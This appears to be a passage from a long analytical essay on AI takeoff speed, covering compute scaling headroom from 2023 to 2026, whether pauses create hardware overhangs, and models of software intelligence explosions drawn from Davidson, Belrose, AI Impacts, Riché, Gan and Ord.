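Other OpenAI statements keep parts of the 2023 case. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company learns about safety from releasing systems in stages, not just from theory, which is close to the claim that time with powerful AI is especially valuable. *AI progress and recommendations* calls on frontier developers to share safety research and ways to reduce racing between them. This addresses the need for coordination, but coordination is desirable whether AGI arrives early or late.

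According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI no longer expects one dramatic breakthrough and now sees AGI as the result of steady improvements. Steady progress makes a hardware overhang less likely, but chips could still pile up if research stopped while factories kept running. OpenAI's belief in steady progress doesn't settle whether an earlier AGI would take off more slowly, and it is unclear whether the company still thinks it would.

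## How much room is left to scale up compute, 2023 to 2026

During a delay, a hardware overhang grows because chips accumulate, but the room to increase spending shrinks if developers keep taking a larger share of the world's chips and money. If AGI arrives while developers use only a small share of both, they can therefore scale it up quickly once its value is clear, without any new factories.

If AGI arrives early because of better algorithms, most of the room to scale up compute is still unused, whereas if it arrives early because investment surged, some of that room is already gone.

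### From 1% of the world's chips to all of them

Davidson splits spending on the largest training run into two parts, the world's total spending on AI compute and the share that goes to one run. He estimated that the total would double every three years, based on chipmakers' revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how quickly countries had expanded munitions production in wartime. The share can rise much faster, because raising it requires no new chips. In 2023 he estimated that the share had room to grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, and this would fall to 1 to 2 OOMs by 2030. He expected the share to grow about threefold a year once investors saw what AI was worth, until it reached a limit.

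At threefold a year, a run that starts with 1% of the world's AI compute would take just over four years to grow a hundredfold and use all of it:

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The world's stock of chips also grows. If it too triples every year, the run grows ninefold a year and ends up 10,000 times larger. Two of those four OOMs come from the run's rising share of the stock. Once that share can't rise further, the run can only triple each year, along with the stock.

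In practice, no single training run would get every chip. In Davidson's model, the largest run uses about 10% of the world's compute a few years after investment surges. At the pace in his model, going from 1% to 10% takes 2.1 years.

Threefold growth may also be too fast. Davidson gives a growth rate of 72% beside it, and because he reports continuous rates, this means slightly more than doubling each year. Doubling also fits his overall pace of 0.7 OOMs a year, 0.3 of which comes from the rising share.

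Actual growth has been slower still. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a training run that followed this trend would have increased its share of the stock by a factor of about 1.7. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled that year, which raised its share by only a third.

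| How fast the run's share grows each year | Basis | Years from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Davidson's stated pace | 4.2 |
| 2-fold | Davidson's 72% growth rate, roughly | 6.6 |
| 1.7-fold | Training compute against the world's stock, 2025 | 9 |
| 1.33-fold | OpenAI's compute against the world's stock, 2025 | 16 |

Developers might scale up compute much faster if they knew that AGI was within reach. But the slower rates come from years when investors were already spending heavily on AI, so matching Davidson's pace would take a more determined effort than the boom has produced so far.

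### Existing chips, new chips and new factories

The quickest way to scale up is to reassign chips that are already running, which takes months at most. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of a second site. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has as much computing power as about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

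Compute costs more when a developer needs it quickly. Anthropic also secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that this was a main cause of the company's operating loss. The hourly price of AI chips had already risen by about 30% by May. A developer that tried to rent a large part of the world's chips at once would push prices up much further, because few of them are idle. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

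The developer would also need the owners to agree. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so five contracts could cover most of it. But Google and Meta have their own AI laboratories.

Buying a larger share of new chips takes a year or so. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In Anthropic's largest chip financing, investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, but Epoch AI expects them to pay it out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). Anthropic had announced the wider building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI therefore doubts that finance will be the first constraint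 on the leading companies.

New chips matter more than the old stock when output is growing this fast. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If the total tripled that year, about 13 million of those were sold in 2025, and a buyer who took half of them would have owned a third of all the AI chips ever sold. Shipments of Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom came to 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

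Once a developer has most of the existing chips and most of the new ones, its compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories, data centres and power plants, which takes several years. For example, one group of Anthropic's TPU orders, worth an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, is due between 2028 and 2031.

If AI goes from AGI to superintelligence within a year, new factories will hardly matter, and compute will grow mainly through the use of existing chips and those about to be delivered. New factories do matter if the takeoff starts when AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and lasts five or ten years.

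### What the laboratories had used by late 2026

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If the run lasted three months and the chips averaged 30% of their top speed, which are both guesses, it needed about 217,000 H100s. Roughly 9 million H100 equivalents were operating in the middle of 2025, so Grok 4 used about 2.4% of the world's AI compute while it was training, which left room for a 40-fold increase.

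OpenAI's figures give a second estimate. It had 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could have grown seven- to tenfold by taking everyone else's. But most of its own compute doesn't go into finished models either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The shares for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

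OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used 5% of the company's compute, and 0.6% of the world's:

0.125 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

That leaves room for a 160-fold increase, of which OpenAI could get a factor of 20 without acquiring a single chip.

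Developers would have difficulty using the full factor of 20. They run experiments to find out what to train, so a company that stopped experimenting to free up chips for one enormous run might waste that run. Denain and Wu also note that experiments leave chips idle more of the time than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. And a company that stops serving customers loses the revenue that pays for the chips.

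Anthropic has less to gain from cutting off customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, and that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66%. Devoting all of its compute to those three uses would increase them by at most half. After AGI arrives, though, its owners may care less about the next training run than about running as many copies of it as possible, and chips that serve customers are well suited to that.

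Grok 4 is more than a year old. If the largest training run has kept growing fivefold a year while the world's stock of compute tripled each year, the run's share of that stock would have doubled to about 5% by late 2026. That would leave room for a 20-fold increase, or 1.3 OOMs. The OpenAI estimate gives 2.2 OOMs. Davidson expected 1 to 2 OOMs to be left in 2030, so the room left may have shrunk to that size about four years earlier than he expected.

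How much of this room developers have used since 2023 is harder to estimate. Subtracting what is left from Davidson's 3 to 4 OOMs gives 0.8 to 2.7, and growth rates suggest the low end. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the trend for training compute was about fivefold a year. The largest run's share would then have roughly doubled each year, a gain of less than one OOM by late 2026. In 2023 its share may not have risen at all, because new capacity was growing about sixfold a year. Davidson's starting figure was probably too high, and the boom has mostly increased the total supply of chips rather than the share used in one run.

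The trend in training compute may not have held, either. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to market pressure to release sooner. A company that chooses a smaller run still has the chips for a larger one, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI to return to larger runs.

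All these estimates are rough because the laboratories publish little. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts of power (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025). Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic's prospectus gives sums of money, but not gigawatts or the share of its compute that comes from each kind of chip. The world total is also uncertain, because it depends on how long buyers take to install the chips they have bought. About 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

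The biggest gap in the evidence is that Epoch AI has little data on the size of the largest closed-model training runs since early 2025. If the true share were three times the estimate or a third of it, the remaining room would change by half an order of magnitude, which is one year of growth at Davidson's pace.

### Money, memory and power

Total spending on AI also has less room to grow than it did. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year, although some of it goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance. Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Davidson had assumed that spending on a single training run could outgrow the economy until it reached about 1% of world output. The whole industry's spending is now near that level, but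 OpenAI spent only about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released in 2024 and early 2025. A single run could still take a much larger share of the total, but a tenfold rise in the total would require about a tenth of world output.

Much of the next increase will depend on borrowing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that, as of June, the capital spending of five cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute, according to Financial Express. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending, and could struggle if growth keeps slowing. If AI companies failed to pay, the chips would still exist and whoever later built AGI might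 rent them cheaply, so a financial crash could leave a hardware overhang.

Memory limits how much work the chips can do. Fast memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chips' components by early 2026, up from 52% two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. If AGI arrived in 2027 and needed as much memory as today's frontier models, its owners could therefore run at most 171 million copies, even with every chip in the world. Davidson estimated ten trillion copies for an AGI that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train. But he counted only tens of thousands of people working on software for the most advanced AI, so even 33 million copies would outnumber them hundreds of times over.

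Power limits where the chips can go. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July they used about as much power as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, so it might soon need as much power as all the world's AI chips did in January 2026. Sites with a large grid connection are scarce. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack split one 1.4-gigawatt project across five sites, working with several developers, partly to avoid waiting for any one of them.

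The largest single sites have kept growing despite this. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 100,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 300,000 at an Amazon site for Anthropic in Indiana in June 2025. This rate is about 3.3-fold a year, slower than the fivefold trend in training compute. If both trends continue, the largest runs will increasingly have to be spread over several sites, and a developer that suddenly wanted a run 20 times larger would have to link data centres owned by different companies.

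### If growth in compute slows around 2030

The leading companies can outgrow the industry only until they have most of its chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's stock triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even though each dollar buys more compute over time. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it every year would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, equal to about 7% of world output in 2025. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. One commenter on an online forum thought the present pace could last two or three more years at most, and that a gradual slowdown would probably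 start sooner.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may simply have been waiting for Nvidia's next chips.

A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop computing power from growing. Suppose spending on chips stays flat after a year in which the total stock of computing power tripled, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, about the historical rate. If owners retire no chips, the stock still grows by 87% in the first year and 60% in the second. After four years it is about six times larger, compared with 81 times if it had kept tripling every year.

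This would make a later takeoff slower, if takeoff starts before AGI. At the growth rates of early 2025, developers would cross a four-OOM gap in 3.7 years without extra help from AI. Suppose instead that a run can no longer increase its share, that physical compute grows by only 30% a year, and that algorithms still become three times as efficient:

4 / log₁₀(1.3 × 3) ≈ 6.8 years

When compute grows more slowly, the transition from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to AGI takes nearly twice as long. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, since researchers test them on the same chips, and that would make the transition even longer. So if AI still can't automate even a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2031, we should expect slower progress from that threshold to AGI than if AI had reached it in 2027, unless AI has by then made the economy grow fast enough to pay for more chips.

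A hardware overhang could still speed up progress after AGI, since the world will have far more chips in 2034 than in 2027 even if growth is slow. If AGI arrives late, progress could therefore be slow in the years before it but fast in the months after, especially if copies of the AGI can improve their own software without new hardware.

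## Whether a pause builds up an overhang, 2023 to 2026

A pause delays AGI without making it harder to build, so it is a good test of whether delay makes takeoff faster. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make takeoff faster. Most proposals at the time covered only software, because hardware has many other uses and its development is politically much harder to stop. Graphics chips had been doubling in performance per dollar every 2.5 years. If this continued, as Belrose expected, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments ended the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all of this extra computing power to train new models.

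Belrose thought that ending the pause in stages would only partly help, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would phase out the pause carefully. She expected some countries to stay outside the agreement, and the others to come under pressure to lift the pause quickly as those countries caught up. One critic replying to *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing every limit makes a fast takeoff more likely.

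In early 2025, effective compute was growing twelvefold a year, so developers gained a factor of 16 about every 13 months. A sixteenfold gain from cheaper chips over a ten-year pause would therefore produce a jump of about one year's progress. A much larger jump is possible only if other things also accumulate during the pause.

### What stops and what continues

One commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay written in August 2023, described a much larger jump after only three years. The commenter assumed that governments would cap the largest training runs and leave everything else alone. Three new generations of chips, each four times better, would give a factor of 64. Algorithms would improve at least as much, and developers would double their spending on the largest run each year:

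64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

This estimate is too high. It implies 32-fold growth a year, far above the twelvefold growth of early 2025, so developers would come out of the pause well ahead of where they would have been without one. Combining Belrose's figure for chips with Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year gives a total of about 500-fold. That is still large, but most of it comes from algorithms and money, and a broader pause would hold back at least the algorithms.

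| What stops for three years | What builds up | Possible jump in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | Cheaper chips, better algorithms, more money | 500-fold |
| All research on AI capabilities | Cheaper chips, more money | 18-fold |
| All research on AI capabilities, and investors stop raising their spending | Cheaper chips | 2.3-fold |
| Only the production of chips | Very little, because training continues | Close to none |

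In the last case, algorithms keep improving, but developers use each improvement as soon as they find it. When chip production resumes, factories still take years to expand. Another commenter favoured pausing chip factories for this reason, arguing that people can make up for lost time in software but not for a five-year delay in opening a large factory.

A third commenter agreed with the essay that a pause on all AI research would not create a large overhang, but thought such a pause was unrealistic. In the commenter's view, capping only the largest runs would leave about 90% of the problem, because current models are already valuable enough to keep research going. New companies could also use the time to catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be ready to race when the cap ended.

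A cap on training also doesn't limit how many copies of an AI people can run. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. If governments limit training runs while factories keep making chips, then the longer the pause lasts, the more copies people will be able to run of the first AI trained after it.

### How much of the lost progress comes back

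According to a post by AI Impacts, a pause leads to rapid progress later only if the restrictions end suddenly or developers find a way around them, and progress then catches up with where it would have been. Developers could return to the old trend, or they could continue at the old pace from where they stopped. AI Impacts treats these as two extremes and thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

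For example, suppose effective compute grows by one OOM a year. AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks after three OOMs, and AGI arrives after five. A pause begins at the end of year 2 and lasts three years.

| What happens after the pause | AI can automate a fifth of tasks | AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no pause | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Progress resumes at the old pace | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |
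| Progress resumes at twice the old pace | Year 5.5 | Year 6.5 | 1 year |
| Progress returns to the old trend within a year | Year 5.25 | Year 5.75 | 6 months |

Even with full catch-up, AGI arrives nine months later than without the pause, but takeoff is four times as fast. This result depends on AGI arriving during the catch-up year. If AI needed eight OOMs to automate a fifth of tasks and ten to reach AGI, progress would return to its old pace by year 6, and takeoff would last from year 8 to year 10, as it would have without a pause. A pause therefore speeds up takeoff most when it comes just before or during takeoff.

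Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because they learn from each training run. AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. When progress is gradual, feedback from useful AI also brings AGI sooner, and a pause interrupts that feedback.

*Against argument from overhang risk* adds that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI progress needs. Companies would spend less on chip research, factories and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in order, so developers couldn't do it all at once when the pause ended. Chips were also scarce in 2023, even though nobody had paused. The essay argues that if chipmakers were that cautious during a boom, they might be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

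Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers and that people would keep using existing AI models. The point about gamers is much weaker now that the leading companies buy AI chips by the million. The point about existing models has become stronger, because OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025. That demand would continue under a cap on large training runs, but not under a pause that made investors give up on AI.

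The essay also argues that even if an overhang exists, developers would need time to use it. If takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, and developers need two years to put the extra chips and algorithms to work, the pause hasn't shortened takeoff. People would lose much time with increasingly powerful systems only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most, and the author doubted that they could.

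In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents in which something outside a technology stopped its progress, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The closest he found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend.

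Jet engines improved during those years because aircraft needed them, and racing cars made up almost none of the market. AI chips, by contrast, are used mainly for AI, and Google's TPUs have no other use. Heninger also thinks governments rarely end a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. His search is evidence against a large overhang, but few of the technologies he studied could be improved just by buying more of one input, as AI can be with compute.

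### More money, less software progress

Pausing software research delays AGI, and spending more on training brings it forward. In a simple model that Maxime Riché published in 2024, both make the explosive phase of takeoff faster. That phase begins when AI can do almost all cognitive work, for example more than 90% of it. Riché measures how fast capability grows at its peak, not how long takeoff lasts. Capability is a sum of three terms, each counted in OOMs:

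capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

The explosive phase starts when this sum reaches 36, which corresponds to 10³⁶ FLOP. If developers add two OOMs of investment, software has to contribute two fewer to reach 36. Those two OOMs of software improvement are still available when the explosive phase begins, and AI researchers can make them quickly because they don't have to wait for factories.

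More investment also means a larger training computer, which can run more copies of the finished AI. Riché assumes that 100 times as much investment allows ten times as many copies, because developers spend part of the money on more training data instead of a bigger model. Ten times as many copies do about three times as much research.

Riché then supposed that developers used up their room for investment growth three times as fast before the explosive phase. The peak rate rose from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year without the effect of the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. These absolute figures are only illustrative, because Riché chose several inputs fairly arbitrarily. If investment would have reached its limit before the explosive phase anyway, spending more early does not change the peak.

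This complicates Altman's case for hurrying. The explosive phase is faster if developers bring AGI forward by spending more before investment has peaked, and slower if they do it by improving software, because they have already made some of the easy gains. An early surge in spending could still lengthen takeoff as Davidson measures it, but Riché considers only the end of that period. When Riché raised the growth of investment in Davidson's own model, the model's peak speed also rose.

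The result follows largely from assuming that the explosive phase starts at a fixed total and that software has the most room left and uses it up fastest. Riché also treats the room for investment as fixed, but one commenter objected that it doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. Spending quickly gives that room less time to grow, so the model probably underestimates how much early investment could soften takeoff.

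### Takeoff models with growing compute

Three papers that Gan published in late 2026 share a model in which compute keeps growing during a pause. Gan measures capability, *F*, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that dominates top human experts. It grows at this rate:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *K* is the laboratory's compute, *x* is the share it uses for capability research, and φ is how productive that research is with AI at the current level. Compute doubles every six months, and φ rises tenfold between the two milestones. A laboratory at full speed devotes half its compute to capability research. Gan sets the remaining constant so that takeoff lasts 18 months, as the AI Futures Project estimates.

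Because of the square root, four times as much compute makes research only twice as fast, so research speed doubles every 12 months. The research effort between months *a* and *b* is then proportional to 2^(*b*/12) − 2^(*a*/12). At full speed, the whole takeoff requires:

2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83

If the laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months, it has to do the same amount of research starting in month 12:

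2^(*T*/12) − 2 ≈ 1.83, so *T* ≈ 23.2 months

The laboratory loses 12 months but finishes only about five months late. The table applies the same formula to other kinds of pause, including two in which compute grows more slowly while research is stopped.

| Restriction | AI dominates top experts | Time spent on the second half of the capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | 2.9 months |
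| Research stops in months 0–12 and compute quadruples | Month 23.2 | 2.1 months |
| Research stops in months 0–12 and compute doubles | Month 26.4 | 2.5 months |
| Research stops in months 0–12 and compute doesn't grow | Month 30 | 2.9 months |
| Research stops in months 12–24 and compute quadruples | Month 27.3 | 1.7 months |
| Research gets 7.7% of compute throughout | Month 30 | 3.8 months |

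A pause makes takeoff moderately steeper. Right after a pause in the first year, research is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been at the same capability, and by the end it is about 35% faster. A later pause has a stronger effect on the final stage of takeoff, because the laboratory reaches the top capability levels with a larger compute surplus. A permanent limit on research makes takeoff more gradual.

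Whether the pause shortens takeoff depends on whether it counts as part of takeoff. Measured from the Automated Coder, takeoff lasts 23.2 months including the pause, compared with 18 months without a pause. If the same pause came just before the Automated Coder, takeoff would start with four times as much compute and last only 11.2 months, as Sandberg's argument implies.

A laboratory doesn't have to use the extra compute for capability research. After a 12-month pause, it could cut research from 50% of its compute to 12.5% and follow the original 18-month path exactly. Competition makes this hard to do alone. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing laboratories complete takeoff in 18 months, while a rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. By the formula above, that rule would hold research to about 0.06% of compute,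 since compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold over the longer takeoff. If only one laboratory adopts the rule, its rivals also slow down, but not to the pace the rule would set.

The first paper doesn't test whether a pause creates an overhang, because Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever laboratories do. If a pause cuts demand for chips, the extra speed shrinks or disappears, as the table shows in the rows where compute doubles only once or not at all. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute rather than to its square root, and takeoff still lasted 18 months without a pause, the first pause in the table would end takeoff in month 20.8 instead of 23.2. The value of φ doesn't affect these end dates. The equation also rules out jumps, so it can't show whether a pause would make takeoff sudden.

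Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the model to two countries that have agreed to pause. The second country starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

progress per month = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − own capability)

The first term grows with the second country's compute and the ability of its AI. The other represents ideas that spread from the leader, which supply 81% of the second country's progress at the start. If the leader stopped at once, the second country would need 12 months to catch up. After both had paused for 24 months, a secret programme would need 5.74 months to cover the same distance. By then its compute would have grown 16-fold and its own research would be four times as fast, although ideas would spread no faster than before.

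An overhang could therefore help end the pause that created it. As a secret advance becomes quicker, each country has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring the other. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs, but the example suggests how a pause could end suddenly, which is one of AI Impacts' two conditions for a jump.

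A short pause at one laboratory is a poor test of whether pauses build up an overhang. In Gan's model, if a laboratory stops capability research for two weeks at the start of takeoff, its compute grows by 6% and its research is 3% faster when it resumes. It finishes about five days late instead of 14, a difference too small to notice among the ordinary delays of building a new AI model. Its competitors also keep training and buying chips, so the pause wouldn't show how chipmakers or investors would respond if the whole industry stopped. It could show how quickly a laboratory can restart its training runs and whether its researchers found improvements during the pause that improved the next run.

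## When AI improves its own software, 2025 to 2026

Takeoff might be faster after a pause because developers would have more chips. But they may not need extra chips if AI can speed up its own development by finding better algorithms. In a software intelligence explosion, this kind of progress accelerates with little or no growth in hardware. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes one that takes about a year to reach superintelligence. It avoids most of the delays from building factories and satisfying regulators, so it ends with a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that has otherwise hardly changed. He also expects AI companies to release few new models along the way, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding up AI progress.

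The speed of such a takeoff depends on how many chips already exist, how many AGI needs and how much more efficient algorithms can still become. All three could differ between 2027 and 2045.

### How better algorithms add AI researchers

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord of Oxford University starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how technology grows:

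d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how much AI work developers get from a unit of physical compute. The left side of the equation is how fast it rises.
- *L* is the amount of labour that goes into research.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
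- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3 and algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same researchers improve them at only half the previous percentage rate.

Ord then supposes that AIs do all the research. The amount of AI labour is physical compute, *C*, multiplied by efficiency:

*L* = *C* × *A*

When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the first equation and dividing by *A* gives the rate at which efficiency grows:

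growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds enough researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and progress accelerates. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by 58%. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows even though AIs do all the work.

Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, since the AIs become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as a rough lower bound because developers could also use the AIs to make more intelligent ones, and the fastest route presumably combines both.

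### The same equation at an early and a late date

Ord doesn't ask how the date of takeoff affects its speed, but a small addition to his equation gives an illustration. Let *K* be the effective compute that it takes to run one AI with the output of one human researcher. (In Gan's equation *K* stood for compute itself.) A higher *K* means a harder AGI, and the amount of AI labour becomes:

*L* = *C* × *A* / *K*

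Suppose takeoff starts when AI labour reaches a fixed amount, such as the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. At that moment *A* must equal *L* × *K* / *C*. Since *L* is the same in every case, the growth rate at the start of takeoff varies only with hardware and difficulty:

starting growth rate ∝ (*C* / *K*)^β

The table uses β = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. In the early takeoff, efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. All these values are invented.

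| Case | Hardware | Difficulty | Starting growth rate | Time until AI labour has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early takeoff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.4 years |
| Delay only adds hardware | 100 | 1 | 4 | 1.4 years |
| AGI is harder and hardware falls behind | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 10.8 years |
| AGI is harder and hardware keeps pace | 100 | 100 | 1 | 5.4 years |

If a delay only adds hardware, developers have enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers on fairly inefficient algorithms, and those AIs can still make the easy improvements. If AGI is 100 times harder and there are only ten times as many chips, developers have to make algorithms ten times as efficient before takeoff can begin. This uses up more of the easy improvements, so the AIs start with harder problems.

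In this illustration, the start date affects takeoff speed only through how efficient algorithms are by then. If researchers keep improving algorithms, those of 2045 will be better than those of 2027, and a takeoff that starts in 2045 will begin more slowly however many chips there are. Hardware can match the difficulty, as in the last row, only if algorithms have not improved in the meantime. A late takeoff is faster than an early one only if something such as a pause holds algorithms back while chips accumulate.

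The result is different if AI labour doesn't build up gradually. In the case that worried Sandberg in 2010, AI can't do research until somebody has a missing idea. If the idea comes late, when there are 100 times as many chips and nothing else has changed, takeoff begins with 100 times as many AI researchers. The starting growth rate is then 100^λ times as high, which is ten times if λ is 0.5. Better algorithms would raise it further if λ is greater than β. Someone who expects AGI to come from a sudden insight should therefore expect a later software explosion to be faster, unless the insight also needs far more compute.

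### What the equation leaves out

The most important simplification is that compute stays constant during takeoff, which Ord justifies by assuming that efficiency grows much faster. That is reasonable for a takeoff of a few months, but less so for one of several years. In the scenario that Gan built on the AI Futures Project's estimates, a laboratory's compute grows eightfold during an 18-month takeoff. Without that growth, the same research would take about 32 months by Gan's formula, so new chips account for nearly half of the speed even in a takeoff that short.

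The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once, but an AI has to finish training before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new way of making chips. The short loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the longer loops produce improvements too.

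He illustrates this with a toy model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Computers first double in speed in two years. AIs running on them then work twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, however, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, and computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. From then on, they grow at a steady rate, becoming 16 times faster every year.

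A minimum generation time also limits how much a large stock of chips can speed up a late takeoff. If each new AI takes at least three months to train and superintelligence is eight generations away, takeoff lasts at least two years, no matter how many chips are available. Extra chips shorten it only if they make each generation a bigger step.

Algorithms may also reach a limit. Ord lists several possible limits, from a shortage of training data to the best that any neural network could do with a given amount of compute. In the table, the harder AGI of the late takeoff starts with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the early takeoff, so it has one order of magnitude less room for improvement. It could therefore run out of software improvements first and have to wait for chips.

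### Two forecasts that link date and speed

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares takeoffs that start by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Takeoff here starts when AI can do all AI research and development. Forethought expects the 2035 takeoff to be slower than the 2027 one, and the 2045 takeoff to be slower still.

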